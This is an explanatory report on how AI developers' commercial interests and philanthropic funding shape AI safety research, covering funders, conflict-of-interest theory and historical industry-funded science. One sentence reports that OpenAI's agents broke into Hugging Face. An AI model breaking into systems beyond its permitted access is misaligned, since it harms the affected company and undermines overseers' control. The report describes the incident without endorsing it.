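# How the AI industry's commercial incentives affect safety philanthropy and safety research

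## Who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research aims to find, measure or reduce harm from AI systems. These harms range from present misuse, such as help with a cyberattack, to the possibility that people lose control of systems more capable than themselves. Much of this work happens inside AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, which train and sell advanced AI models. Much of the rest depends on donors who made their fortunes in the technology industry, in some cases partly from those same companies. Developers therefore pay for, or have close ties to, research whose results could reduce their sales or delay their products. Their commercial interest may affect which problems researchers study, what they find and what they publish.

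Technical AI safety research has several branches. Alignment researchers try to make a system act as its makers intend. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations to learn how it reaches its answers. Control researchers look for ways to stop a model from doing damage even if it tries to, and evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. Other people in the field work on law, policy and advocacy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a tally on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the field had only about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical ones, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures are educated guesses based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn presence and output. One reader pointed out that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher.

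### The four sources of money

AI developers, the foundations and funds they created, private philanthropies, and governments all pay for AI safety research, but nobody publishes accounts covering all of it. Coefficient Giving, the largest private funder, reports its own totals in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The fullest record of smaller funders is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a small grantmaking platform, which relays what funders publish and fills the gaps with estimates. Olson (2026) counts developers' staff in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, a Bloomberg column whose figures Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* repeats.

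| Who pays | Latest estimate | Limits of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | About 373 full-time safety staff at four companies (March 2026) | No budgets or computing costs; Meta missing | Olson, via Mentat |
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Apparently leaves out policy grants | Coefficient Giving |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $63 million recommended in the main round of 2026; $35 million in 2025 | Includes some grants outside AI | Manifund |
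| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in 2025 | Awards from three 2026 calls still unannounced | Manifund |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million in preparation (June 2026) | No list of recipients; covers much besides research | Manifund |
| Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million since October 2023 | No new recipients in 2026 | Manifund |
| Governments | About 135 staff at UK, EU and US bodies (2025) | Leaves out research grants and Chinese bodies | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* |

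The developers' row is the least reliable. Olson's figure of 373 people covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Anthropic and xAI, and is 3.4% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000. About 200 of the 373 are at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. The LessWrong tally, made some months earlier, lists only 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic. Growth over those months can hardly explain such a wide gap. The tally includes only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, judged largely by what they published, and its author conceded that the numbers might be too low. Mentat objects that nobody has defined what Olson's figure measures.

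The choice between the two counts matters a good deal for judging the industry's influence. By the tally's numbers, developers employ roughly 15% of technical safety researchers. If Olson's count replaces the tally's entries for the same companies, the share exceeds 40%, though some of the 373 people she counts may do product safety work that outsiders would not call research.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest private philanthropy funding AI safety research. Its main donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation, Good Ventures, held about $10 billion, according to an Observer survey of technology donors. Other donors supplied over $200 million of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants across all causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety,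 security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024, and $352 million in August 2026 alone. Commitments often cover several years, so spending lags behind them. The largest is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which developed much of the work on AI control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

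Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, set up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving and for years was its only funder, so until recently it was a source of money independent of Moskovitz. In the 2026 main round, however, Manifund records $34.1 million from Tallinn and $29.0 million from Moskovitz. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly supports academics; Ohio State's *Event Recap* mentions a $500,000 award to three of the university's researchers for AI safety. Adding up the 2025 giving in Manifund's table puts Coefficient's share at about 70%, with some double counting where one funder passes money to another. Few new donors have arrived. The July 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* says that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time.

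The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, owns a large stake in OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of the company, runs the foundation's "AI resilience" programme. In June 2026 the programme was preparing to give $130 million, which would exceed what any private funder except Coefficient gave in 2025. But the programme also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and the foundation had not published a list of grants by 1 November, so the share that goes to safety research is unknown. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, gives much less and seems to be winding down its fund. Companies also give in kind. Nvidia, which makes the chips that most developers use, has promised computing capacity that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

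Governments mostly contribute staff. By the LessWrong tally, the UK's AI Security Institute has about 75 people, the European AI Office 50 and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation 10. Governments also fund research, some of it jointly with companies. OpenAI's share of the £27 million in the British institute's Alignment Project is £5.6 million, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In the United States, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run the AI Forge programme, which offers universities awards of about $1.5 million each.

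Private donors in turn support public testing. In *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), the charity Founders Pledge reports giving $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two non-profits, for tests of whether models manipulate people, which the European AI Office needs to enforce its rules. Founders Pledge argues that all three government bodies must rely on outside expertise to do their basic jobs. It has an interest in that conclusion because it funds such expertise, but the staff numbers make the claim believable.

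### Effective altruism

Several of these funders came out of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out where money or effort does the most good. That led them to cheap health measures in poor countries. It also led them to take an interest in catastrophes that might kill a large part of humanity, including those caused by AI, well before most governments did. Coefficient grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007. Forbes India's *Change agents* traces the founding of both OpenAI and Anthropic in part to the movement's principles. Many early Anthropic employees came from the same circles, as did many people at outside testing organisations such as METR. The movement's name has suffered since the conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire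 and prominent supporter, and Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label".

A grantmaker, the researcher she funds and an employee at Anthropic may have known one another and shared the same views on AI for a decade before any of them had a financial reason to agree. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that financial incentives caused it. It is also weak evidence that they are right, since they did not reach their views independently.

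### Two donor lists

National totals show little about how an individual organisation is funded, and most organisations publish too little detail to show this. Two exceptions are Epoch AI, a non-profit that collects data on AI progress, and MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers.

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. The listed amounts total about $50.1 million, excluding one gift from Schmidt Sciences for which no amount is given. Coefficient gave $47.8 million of that total, or about 96%. Coefficient's latest grant, $22.7 million in October 2026, looks like the first instalment of a three-year renewal worth $68 million, so its share is unlikely to fall soon.

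Epoch names AI developers among its clients and partners, without giving amounts, but none among its donors. It worked with OpenAI to develop FrontierMath, an advanced mathematics test used to compare AI models, including OpenAI's own. It has also evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and ran a small pilot with Anthropic in 2024. Epoch says most of its income comes from donations and grants. When considering a contract, it asks whether it will keep full editorial control over anything publishable, and it aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants would. It also discloses that it invests some of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares.

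The pattern at MATS is nearly identical. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations totaling $20.9 million for 2025, of which Coefficient and Good Ventures together provided $20.0 million, again about 96%. A year earlier they had provided more than half of a far smaller total. Developers again gave no cash, but they did give the use of their models, through Anthropic credits worth $35,000 in late 2024, a Google award worth $100,000 in 2025, research grants of unstated value from Thinking Machines, and OpenAI subscriptions worth $120,000 in March 2026. These contributions are small compared with the cash, but they can be valuable to a trainee whose project requires running thousands of queries on a commercial model.

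Two organisations are too few to generalise from, but others report similar backing. Kairos, which supports student groups and recruits for the field, has raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years. FAR.AI has a somewhat wider base. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Groups like these depend financially on a donor rather than a developer. Several of them could close if Coefficient withdrew its support, whereas MATS would lose very little of its funding if every developer stopped giving. Any commercial influence on them has to come through something less obvious than company donations.

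### How a company's interest could reach research

Commercial incentives affect safety research most directly through employment. A developer decides what its safety staff work on, controls the models and data they use, and has a say in what they publish. Those staff may also own shares in the company. All of this can influence research without anyone ordering a false result. Developers employ at least 15% of technical researchers, and perhaps 40%.

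Grants let a company influence the work of people it does not employ. So far the sums are small compared with Coefficient's, and conditions can limit the funder's influence. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes OpenAI as saying that its contribution to the Alignment Project would not affect how the project selects proposals. Individual donors whose wealth rises with the industry can also make grants. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021 and that the stake has since been moved into a non-profit vehicle. Stan also reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add some $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has now listed its shares, according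 to Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*.

Developers have leverage even over researchers who take none of their money, because they control access to their models. Outsiders can study a commercial system only on its owner's terms, and they need the owner's help to see unreleased models or internal records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of its outside investigators. Redwood depends on grants from Coefficient, but the records it had to examine belonged to OpenAI, and a company can choose not to invite an investigator back.

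Careers are the hardest path of influence to trace, because donor lists don't record expected job offers. In a field of one or two thousand people, a researcher at a non-profit may well hope to work for a developer one day, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Developers also set the going rate for salaries, so Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to budget for higher pay to compete for talent. Grantmakers change jobs too. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Coefficient is trying to draw people the other way through Project Tailwind, which funds founders of new safety organisations. It thinks many of the best candidates now work at the leading AI companies.

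## What counts as a conflict of interest

Salaries, grants, shares and hoped-for jobs at AI developers can all create conflicts of interest, but people use the term loosely, often as a polite word for dishonesty. The most careful definition comes from medicine, where researchers have dealt with drug company money for decades. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, set it out in a 1993 paper, and a committee of the US Institute of Medicine developed it in a 2009 report. The report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement about a primary one.

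The primary interest is the purpose of the professional's work. For a doctor, it is her patients' welfare; for a safety researcher, finding out how dangerous an AI system is and reporting it accurately; and for a grantmaker, choosing the grants that will do the most good. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and the wish to help friends, relatives or students. These are usually acceptable unless they outweigh the primary interest when the professional makes a decision.

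### Conflict, bias and corruption

A conflict of interest is a situation, whereas bias is an effect on someone's judgement and corruption involves intent. Suppose a researcher owns shares in the company whose model she tests. She has a conflict from the day she starts, even if her report is flawless. If the shares lead her to interpret ambiguous results too favourably without noticing, her report is biased. If she hides a bad result to protect the share price, she is corrupt. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, treats any actual distortion of judgement as a separate offence, which may amount to negligence, scientific misconduct or bribery.

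Rules on conflicts of interest apply to types of situation in which judgement has tended to go wrong before, because individual decisions are hard to assess. Outsiders usually can't establish why someone made a decision, and the person may not fully know either. Checking the work takes expertise that most readers lack, and experts may find an error only after it has done harm. Thompson therefore thinks people accused of a conflict miss the point when they answer, as they often do, that money would never sway them or that critics should judge the work instead. Thompson also advises against contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts, because the contrast suggests that a conflict becomes real only when someone gives in to it. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* uses that pair of terms.

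Under this definition, critics of the AI industry can identify a risk by listing financial ties, but they need separate evidence to show that the findings are wrong or the research agenda is skewed.

Conflicts also vary in severity. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is valuable, the relationship is long and close, and the person has wide freedom to decide. The possible harm depends on how important the primary interest is, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews that decision. Thompson adds that peer review is a better check on the results of individual projects than on the direction of research as a whole. A company that influenced only which safety problems researchers study could therefore escape science's main check.

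### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then still a non-profit. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, where he and one other member would oversee its safety and governance work. *OpenAI general support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's published explanation of the grant, presents this partnership as the main benefit, ahead of anything the money would pay for. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to encourage work on alignment.

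Open Philanthropy's write-up of its 2017 grant to OpenAI disclosed the personal ties in a short section near the end. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The conflict was severe by Thompson's tests.

| Thompson's test | The 2017 grant |
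|---|---|
| Value of the secondary interest | Money for the employer of two housemates, one of them a future brother-in-law; no mention of a personal financial stake |
| Length and closeness of the relationship | A shared house, an engagement, three years of payments and a board seat |
| Freedom to decide | Wide; Open Philanthropy thought it "prohibitively difficult" to explain its full thinking on the grant's size |
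| Importance of the primary interest | Reducing risks from advanced AI |
| Scope of the consequences | Much larger than Open Philanthropy's grants to other groups in the area |
| Independent review | None mentioned; Open Philanthropy planned informal yearly reviews of its own |

Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with a leading AI laboratory, and judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best met its criteria, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". It did not name those advisers, so a reader can't tell whether Amodei and Christiano helped to recommend OpenAI, their own employer.

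None of this shows that the grant was a mistake. Thompson accepts that some conflicts are worth tolerating, for instance when only the scientist who holds the patent on a treatment can design a sound trial of it. Open Philanthropy thought OpenAI might become extraordinarily important, which it did, and people who already knew its staff were well placed to gain influence there. Open Philanthropy also consulted other safety organisations and AI laboratories before deciding. Still, it could have used those friendships to build the partnership and left the funding decision to someone without such ties.

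As a board member, Karnofsky also owed loyalty to OpenAI, while having duties to a funder that was supposed to judge OpenAI's progress. The Institute of Medicine's committee calls a clash between two legitimate duties a conflict of obligation. Coefficient now discourages its staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they attend as observers instead.

Readers can weigh all this only because Open Philanthropy published the ties, which it generally stopped doing five months later. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that since August 2017 it has generally kept such disclosures internal, and that it removed most of the old ones from its website, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It left a few in place where the ties were already public or mattered to the case for a grant. Staff who investigate grants must still list relatives, partners,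 close friends, former employers and mentors. Coefficient's lawyers can then recommend an independent reviewer or take the person off the grant. These steps may well protect the decision, but they do less to maintain public confidence, which Thompson counts as the other purpose of conflict rules, because outsiders can't see which ties existed or how they were handled.

### Karnofsky's ties to Anthropic

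Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 to found Anthropic with several colleagues, and Daniela, by then married to Karnofsky, became its president. Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025, as Mathews and Goldman reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (2025). He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models. Strict rules could delay products that his employer and his wife's fortune depend on. Any employee in that job would have a conflict of interest, but Karnofsky's marriage makes his more severe.

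The harder case is when Karnofsky held a senior post at Open Philanthropy while his wife ran Anthropic. This mattered even if Open Philanthropy gave Anthropic no money, because it was funding research into the dangers of advanced AI, and the results could help or hurt every developer. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* later gave an example of a conflict in which a staff member's spouse is an executive at a grantee. That example does not cover a spouse at a company that grantees study or test, although the risk to judgement is similar.

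Karnofsky has left Coefficient but still has influence on former colleagues and friends. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an essay in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had affected Coefficient's grants. Coefficient has rules on disclosure and recusal, so the essay is wrong to claim that no mechanism exists to prevent this. But those rules work best for one person's tie to one grantee. If many of the staff once worked for Karnofsky, a colleague brought in as an independent reviewer may have worked for him too. Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic is a separate, financial tie.

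### The researcher who hopes for a job

A researcher at a non-profit who would like to work for a developer also fits the definition, because professional advancement is a secondary interest. The job might be worth a great deal to her, but she has no relationship with the company yet, and it may never have heard of her. If hoping for a job were enough to count as a conflict, much of the field would have one, and few people would be left to review anyone else's work.

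A sensible rule would take effect when someone applies for a job at an AI company or starts talking to its recruiter. They then have a particular company to disclose, and their employer can move them off work that affects it. Disclosure forms won't capture vaguer hopes of working in the industry, though those hopes can still matter.

### Whether friendship and belief count

Medical researchers disagree about how far to extend the term beyond money. A survey of the US National Library of Medicine's core clinical journals found that 57% required authors to disclose at least one kind of non-financial conflict. Bero and Grundy (2016), who cite this figure in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, oppose the trend. They argue that strong evidence links commercial sponsorship to bias at every stage of research, and that a focus on beliefs or intellectual commitments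 diverts attention from that bias. They would manage non-financial interests separately, through fair representation and accountability. In a later exchange over a proposed typology of non-financial conflicts, they called the label "ethical shorthand" for a variety of issues that affect research (*Not All Influences on Science Are Conflicts of Interest*, 2018).

Some journals treat an author's beliefs as a possible conflict of interest. The philosopher Patrick Lin has pointed out that *Science* asks authors to disclose political, religious or ideological beliefs that might interfere with unbiased publication. He sees a case for this, since churches and political parties can also steer research away from uncomfortable findings, but he worries about where such demands would stop.

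Bero and Grundy's argument is convincing when applied to beliefs. A researcher's view that advanced AI could be catastrophic, or that the danger is exaggerated, is part of the judgement her work requires. She can't set it aside for a project, and anyone who replaced her would have views too.

Thompson and the Institute of Medicine's committee both count favours to friends and family as secondary interests. They explain that rules concentrate on money because it is easier to measure, not because it corrupts more. In AI safety, a purely financial definition would leave out the engagement and the shared house, the most striking facts about the 2017 grant. A marriage or close friendship ties someone to a particular interested party, so she can disclose the relationship and let someone else make the decision.

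Membership of a shared community is harder to classify. People who came into the field through effective altruism can declare individual friendships, but disclosing a shared outlook achieves little if everyone making the decision shares it. Bero and Grundy's idea of fair representation suits this problem better. For example, people from outside the community could help choose grants.

### How often AI researchers disclose their ties

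AI research has weaker disclosure rules than medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots, and found that 27.65% had at least one author affiliated with a company. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018 and peaked at 36% in 2022. At EMNLP, one of the field's main conferences, it was 35% over the whole period, compared with 18% at workshops. The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs these conferences, had no mandatory conflict-of-interest statement for authors. Bosten and Kleinberg recommend adding a statement or checkbox to the submission form.

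Their figures measure contact with industry better than they measure undisclosed conflicts. They count every company affiliation as a conflict, although an author who lists Google as her affiliation has already disclosed the main thing readers need to know. They leave out the professor who lists only her university but also holds a company grant, consults for a start-up or owns shares. Such ties may be common. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a study, based on a very small dataset, in which a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them.

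In 2024, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies such as World Labs and Databricks. A notice added to the article in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it did not name the authors or the companies.

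Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article's conclusion, so they had a reason to emphasise the omission. The company roles that the article left out were also hardly secret, and the people who held them were prominent. But a legislator's aide reading the article might not recognise them, and would have good reason to want to know that some of them ran companies that new rules might restrain. The omission does not show that the article's argument is wrong.

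In July 2026, Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender, philosophers who study how industries influence science, wrote an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose industry ties. It had about 170 signatures when they explained their reasons in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up* (O'Connor and Callender 2026). They wrote that technology companies now fund much AI ethics research through laboratories, fellowships and consulting, while philosophy has almost no norms on disclosure. They left open whether industry has captured the field.

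Even philosophers with industry ties mostly accepted the request for disclosure. Daniel Greco, who does contract work for an AI company, did not object but asked whether journals might later refuse to review industry-funded papers. Callender replied that he and O'Connor wanted only transparency, though he thinks a complete break is justified in special cases such as tobacco and public health. Lin, who signed the letter, asked whether an academic must report every conference trip that someone else paid for. O'Connor thought so, and Callender recalled that drug companies once flew doctors to the Bahamas and Paris.

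The sharpest reply to the letter is Victor Kumar's *Philosophy's Alignment Problem* (2026). Kumar, a philosopher who is enthusiastic about AI and takes no money from the industry, agrees that readers should know who funds an author. An author can make a sound argument and still give weak objections too much room or ignore an inconvenient question. But Kumar thinks the letter goes too far in asking authors to disclose close personal relationships with company employees and to add disclosures to old papers. He also argues that the field's real bias is against AI, because philosophers publish and win grants more easily when they find problems with it, and because it threatens their teaching and perhaps their status. He thinks a few authors with industry money make the literature slightly less lopsided.

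Callender answered that a minority of research can do a lot of damage. Public and non-profit money paid for most of the research that linked smoking to cancer, yet the tobacco industry's smaller body of work still helped to delay action. His example shows that Kumar's claim about the balance of the literature, even if true, would not rule out such damage. But neither counted papers, and Callender did not show that AI companies use philosophers the way tobacco companies used scientists. Kumar makes a stronger point when he says that the same rule should cover every outside funder. He discloses that the John Templeton Foundation supported his own essay.

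### When disclosure makes advice worse

The philosophers' debate assumes that disclosure helps readers, or at least does no harm. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested this assumption with jars of coins. Advisers could study a jar closely. Estimators saw it briefly from a distance, received an adviser's suggestion and then guessed how much money it held. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more the higher the estimator guessed. In half of those latter cases, the estimator learned about the adviser's incentive.

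Advisers with no conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with an undisclosed conflict just over $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. Cain and colleagues give two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers felt morally free to exaggerate once they had warned the estimator, and they also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. The same three researchers examined both mechanisms in follow-up experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

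Guessing at coins in an experiment differs from publishing research, where a scientist has a reputation to lose and other people may repeat her work. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results disagree, and that feedback, sanctions and social norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They are sceptical of the encouraging results, because disclosure worked best where the experiment made it unrealistically clear that the adviser was lying on purpose. A safety researcher who believes her own overly favourable report would give readers no sign of deliberate deception.

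The results suggest that a disclosure form achieves little by itself, although disclosure is still needed because nobody can manage a conflict without knowing about it. Readers of a safety report by a developer's own staff already know who employs the authors. But like the estimators, they have not looked closely at what the report describes, so they need someone without the conflict to examine the model before they can judge the report.

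## How industry money shaped research on tobacco, leaded petrol, medicines and energy

Companies in older industries paid for research on the hazards of their own products long before AI developers did, and court cases and later science have since revealed much about how the money influenced that research. One influence was a funding effect, in which money changes the answers, so that studies paid for by an interested party favour that party more often than other studies of the same question do. The other was an agenda effect, in which money changes which questions researchers ask.

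A cigarette company that pays for a misleading study of smoking and lung cancer causes a funding effect. If it instead pays for a flawless study of air pollution and lung cancer, it contributes to an agenda effect. Anyone can look for a funding effect by comparing studies with different sponsors, but an agenda effect is harder to find because it involves studies that were never done.

### Tobacco

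By 1954 scientists had begun to link smoking to lung cancer. That year the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced the executives that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They had a model in the research foundation that the sugar industry had created in 1943. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that the committee hired that foundation's first scientific director.

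The companies told the public that the committee would pay independent scientists to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. Internal documents that emerged in the 1990s show that their real aim was to convince people that the danger was unproven, as Lisa Bero explains in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. A June 1954 memo from Hill's firm, quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1994), proposed establishing the committee in the public mind as "a constructive force in scientific research". Brandt (2012), in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest*, argues that the campaign depended on creating conflicts of interest between the industry and academics. University scientists could cast doubt on the dangers of smoking more credibly than cigarette makers could.

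Most grants nevertheless went through what looked like ordinary scientific review. Harmon McAllister, the council's last scientific director, described the process in *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, his written testimony for the tobacco companies when the US government sued them. An advisory board of scientists from universities, medical schools and hospitals considered about 100 applications in a typical round, and each member wrote detailed assessments of 15 to 20. The scientific director then used the board's advice to decide which to fund. McAllister testified that no board member had ever worked for a tobacco company. But the companies approved the budget, and until 1991 every chairman of the council was a retired tobacco executive.

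By Bero's account, lawyers began making many of the council's funding decisions in 1966, through a separate process, and the council awarded at least $14.6 million to "special projects" between 1972 and 1991. The general counsel of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1978 that some of these projects were meant to find scientists and doctors who might testify for the industry. Law firms also paid directly for research on genes, stress and low-protein diets as other possible explanations for diseases blamed on smoking.

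The council's work shows the agenda effect because the scientists who took its ordinary grants could be honest. Most of its money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares tobacco and technology companies. Much of it paid for basic research on cancer, which did not threaten cigarette sales. A biochemist who used a grant to study how cancer cells make proteins might do excellent work, and the industry could still cite her grant as proof of its good faith. In 1986 the council boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools it had funded.

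Sato, a scientist on the advisory board, defended the arrangement with a joke about a machine that turns dirty money into clean. *When Researchers Accept Funding From the Tobacco Industry* reports his view that the use of research money matters, not its source. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that grantees faked their results, but it doesn't account for the studies of smoking that the same laboratories might have done with other money, or for what the industry gained from respected names. Warner (1991), in *Tobacco industry scientific advisors*, asked the board's 13 members whether they accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. Only four replied, all saying yes, and two others had said so in their publications. Warner pointed out that the board as a whole had never publicly rejected the industry's position.

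Three tobacco companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research in 1988. A scientific board reviewed some of its projects, and tobacco executives approved the rest. Between 1989 and 1993 the reviewed projects received $11.2 million, and 70% of them examined indoor pollutants other than tobacco smoke. The projects approved by executives received $4.0 million, and almost two-thirds concerned second-hand smoke. Most of those measured people's exposure to smoke rather than its effects on their health. Bero suggests that the industry wanted data to support its claim that exposure was too low to matter. Six researchers funded by the centre testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position.

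The funding effect also appeared in tobacco research. Bero and a colleague examined 106 review articles on second-hand smoke and found that the odds of a review calling it harmless were about 90 times higher if an author had ties to the tobacco industry. No other factor they examined, including the review's quality and whether it had passed peer review, predicted its conclusion.

In at least one case the industry also controlled the analysis. A law firm working for cigarette makers managed a Japanese study meant to discredit an influential paper linking second-hand smoke to lung cancer, and an industry consultant published it in 1995 as sole author. One of the original Japanese investigators, who hadn't known about the publication, still had the data and reported that the consultant had left some of it out, and that the full set changed the conclusion.

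### Leaded petrol

The makers of leaded petrol relied mainly on one scientist, Robert Kehoe of the University of Cincinnati. In 1923 General Motors and its partners began selling petrol with a lead additive to stop engines from knocking. The next year five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey plant that made the additive, and General Motors hired Kehoe to study the hazard. He became medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which sold the additive, and ran a university laboratory that Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont had paid to set up. For about four decades the industry funded most American research on the hazard.

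Kehoe measured lead in exposed workers and in people who had no contact with the additive, including villagers in rural Mexico. He found lead in all of them. He concluded that lead was a natural part of the human body, that people excreted about as much as they took in, and that it did no harm below a threshold of around 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. US health authorities now treat 3.5 micrograms per decilitre as high for a young child. Jerome Nriagu, in a 1998 history of the dispute, summed up Kehoe's rule as "show me the data", meaning that leaded petrol should stay on sale until somebody proved it harmful, which few people outside the industry had the money or equipment to try.

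Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, began studying lead pollution because stray lead from the air and his equipment kept contaminating his samples. He was using lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth, and he built an exceptionally clean laboratory to solve the problem. In *Contaminated and Natural Lead Environments of Man* (1965), he argued that Kehoe had mistaken a typical level of lead for a natural one. Patterson estimated that ordinary Americans carried about 100 times as much lead as people would in an unpolluted world. The Mexican villagers were also a poor baseline, since they probably took in lead from glazed pottery. In 1969 Patterson and two colleagues reported that lead in Greenland's ice had risen more than 200-fold since 800 BC, most steeply after 1940.

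Kehoe was right that everyone he tested carried lead, but he misinterpreted this in a way that favoured his sponsors, which fits the pattern of a funding effect. He may well have believed what he said. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he thought its conclusions naive but still recommended publication. His error lasted so long because hardly anyone without industry money was asking what a natural level of lead would be. Even Patterson's early work on lead in the sea was supported by the American Petroleum Institute, which he later said withdrew the money after he published. The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the first cuts in petrol lead in 1973, and a ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

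### Medicines

Tobacco and lead became famous for how damaging the industries' conduct was, so neither case shows how company money usually affects research. Medicine gives a better idea of the average effect, because researchers have tested thousands of similar products with and without the manufacturer's support. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Lundh and colleagues for the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by sponsor.

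| Outcome | Company-sponsored studies relative to others (risk ratio) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |

By these figures, if 50 of every 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of every 100 company studies would. The company studies' conclusions also agreed with their own results less often. The usual checks on method did not explain the gap, and company studies did better than others at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. A sponsor can follow the rules of good method and still gain an advantage by comparing its drug with a weak rival or a badly chosen dose, or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished.

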